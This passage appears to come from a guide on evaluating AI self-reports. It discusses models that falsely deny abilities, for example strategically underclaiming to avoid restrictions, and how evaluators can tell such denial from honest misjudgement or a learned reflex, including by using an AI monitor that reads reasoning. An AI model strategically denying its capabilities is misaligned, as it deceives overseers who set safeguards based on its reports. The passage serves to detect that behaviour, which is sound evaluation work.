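| Honest misjudgement | The model misjudges similar tasks too, and its report stays the same whatever depends on it |
| Strategic underclaiming | The model can do the task, and denies it mainly when it has something to gain from the denial |

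Several of these causes can occur together. For example, a model trained to refuse chemistry questions might also sincerely underestimate its knowledge of chemistry.

A false denial can look deliberate even when there is no evidence that it is. After the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that "isolationism" was wrong, it said it didn't know the correct word, although it could recognise "unilateralism" and produce it when given one letter. An evaluator who saw only the denial and the later success might suspect concealment.

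Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why behaviour alone rarely establishes strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without trying to deceive its owner. Similarly, a language model might deny an ability because its training rewarded denials on that subject, because it is playing a role, or because the prompt changed what it believes.

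Smith and colleagues suggest telling these apart by changing the situation in ways that should matter only to a strategic model. An evaluator could keep the task fixed and vary what the model believes will happen if it says it has the ability. If the model denies the ability only when admitting it would lead to restrictions on its use, strategic denial is more plausible. If it denies the ability whenever the prompt contains the word "evaluation", whatever the consequences, a learned reflex is more likely. The scenarios should be realistic, because a model may treat an obviously fictional one as role-play.

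The model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model read their trained models' reasoning, and it identified lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Accuracy would probably be lower for other models, because the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

A flag alone can't establish any of this, but the evaluator can report a confirmed mismatch without determining the motive. If a model denies an ability in 19 of 20 reports but succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, nobody should rely on the denials when deciding what safeguards the model needs.
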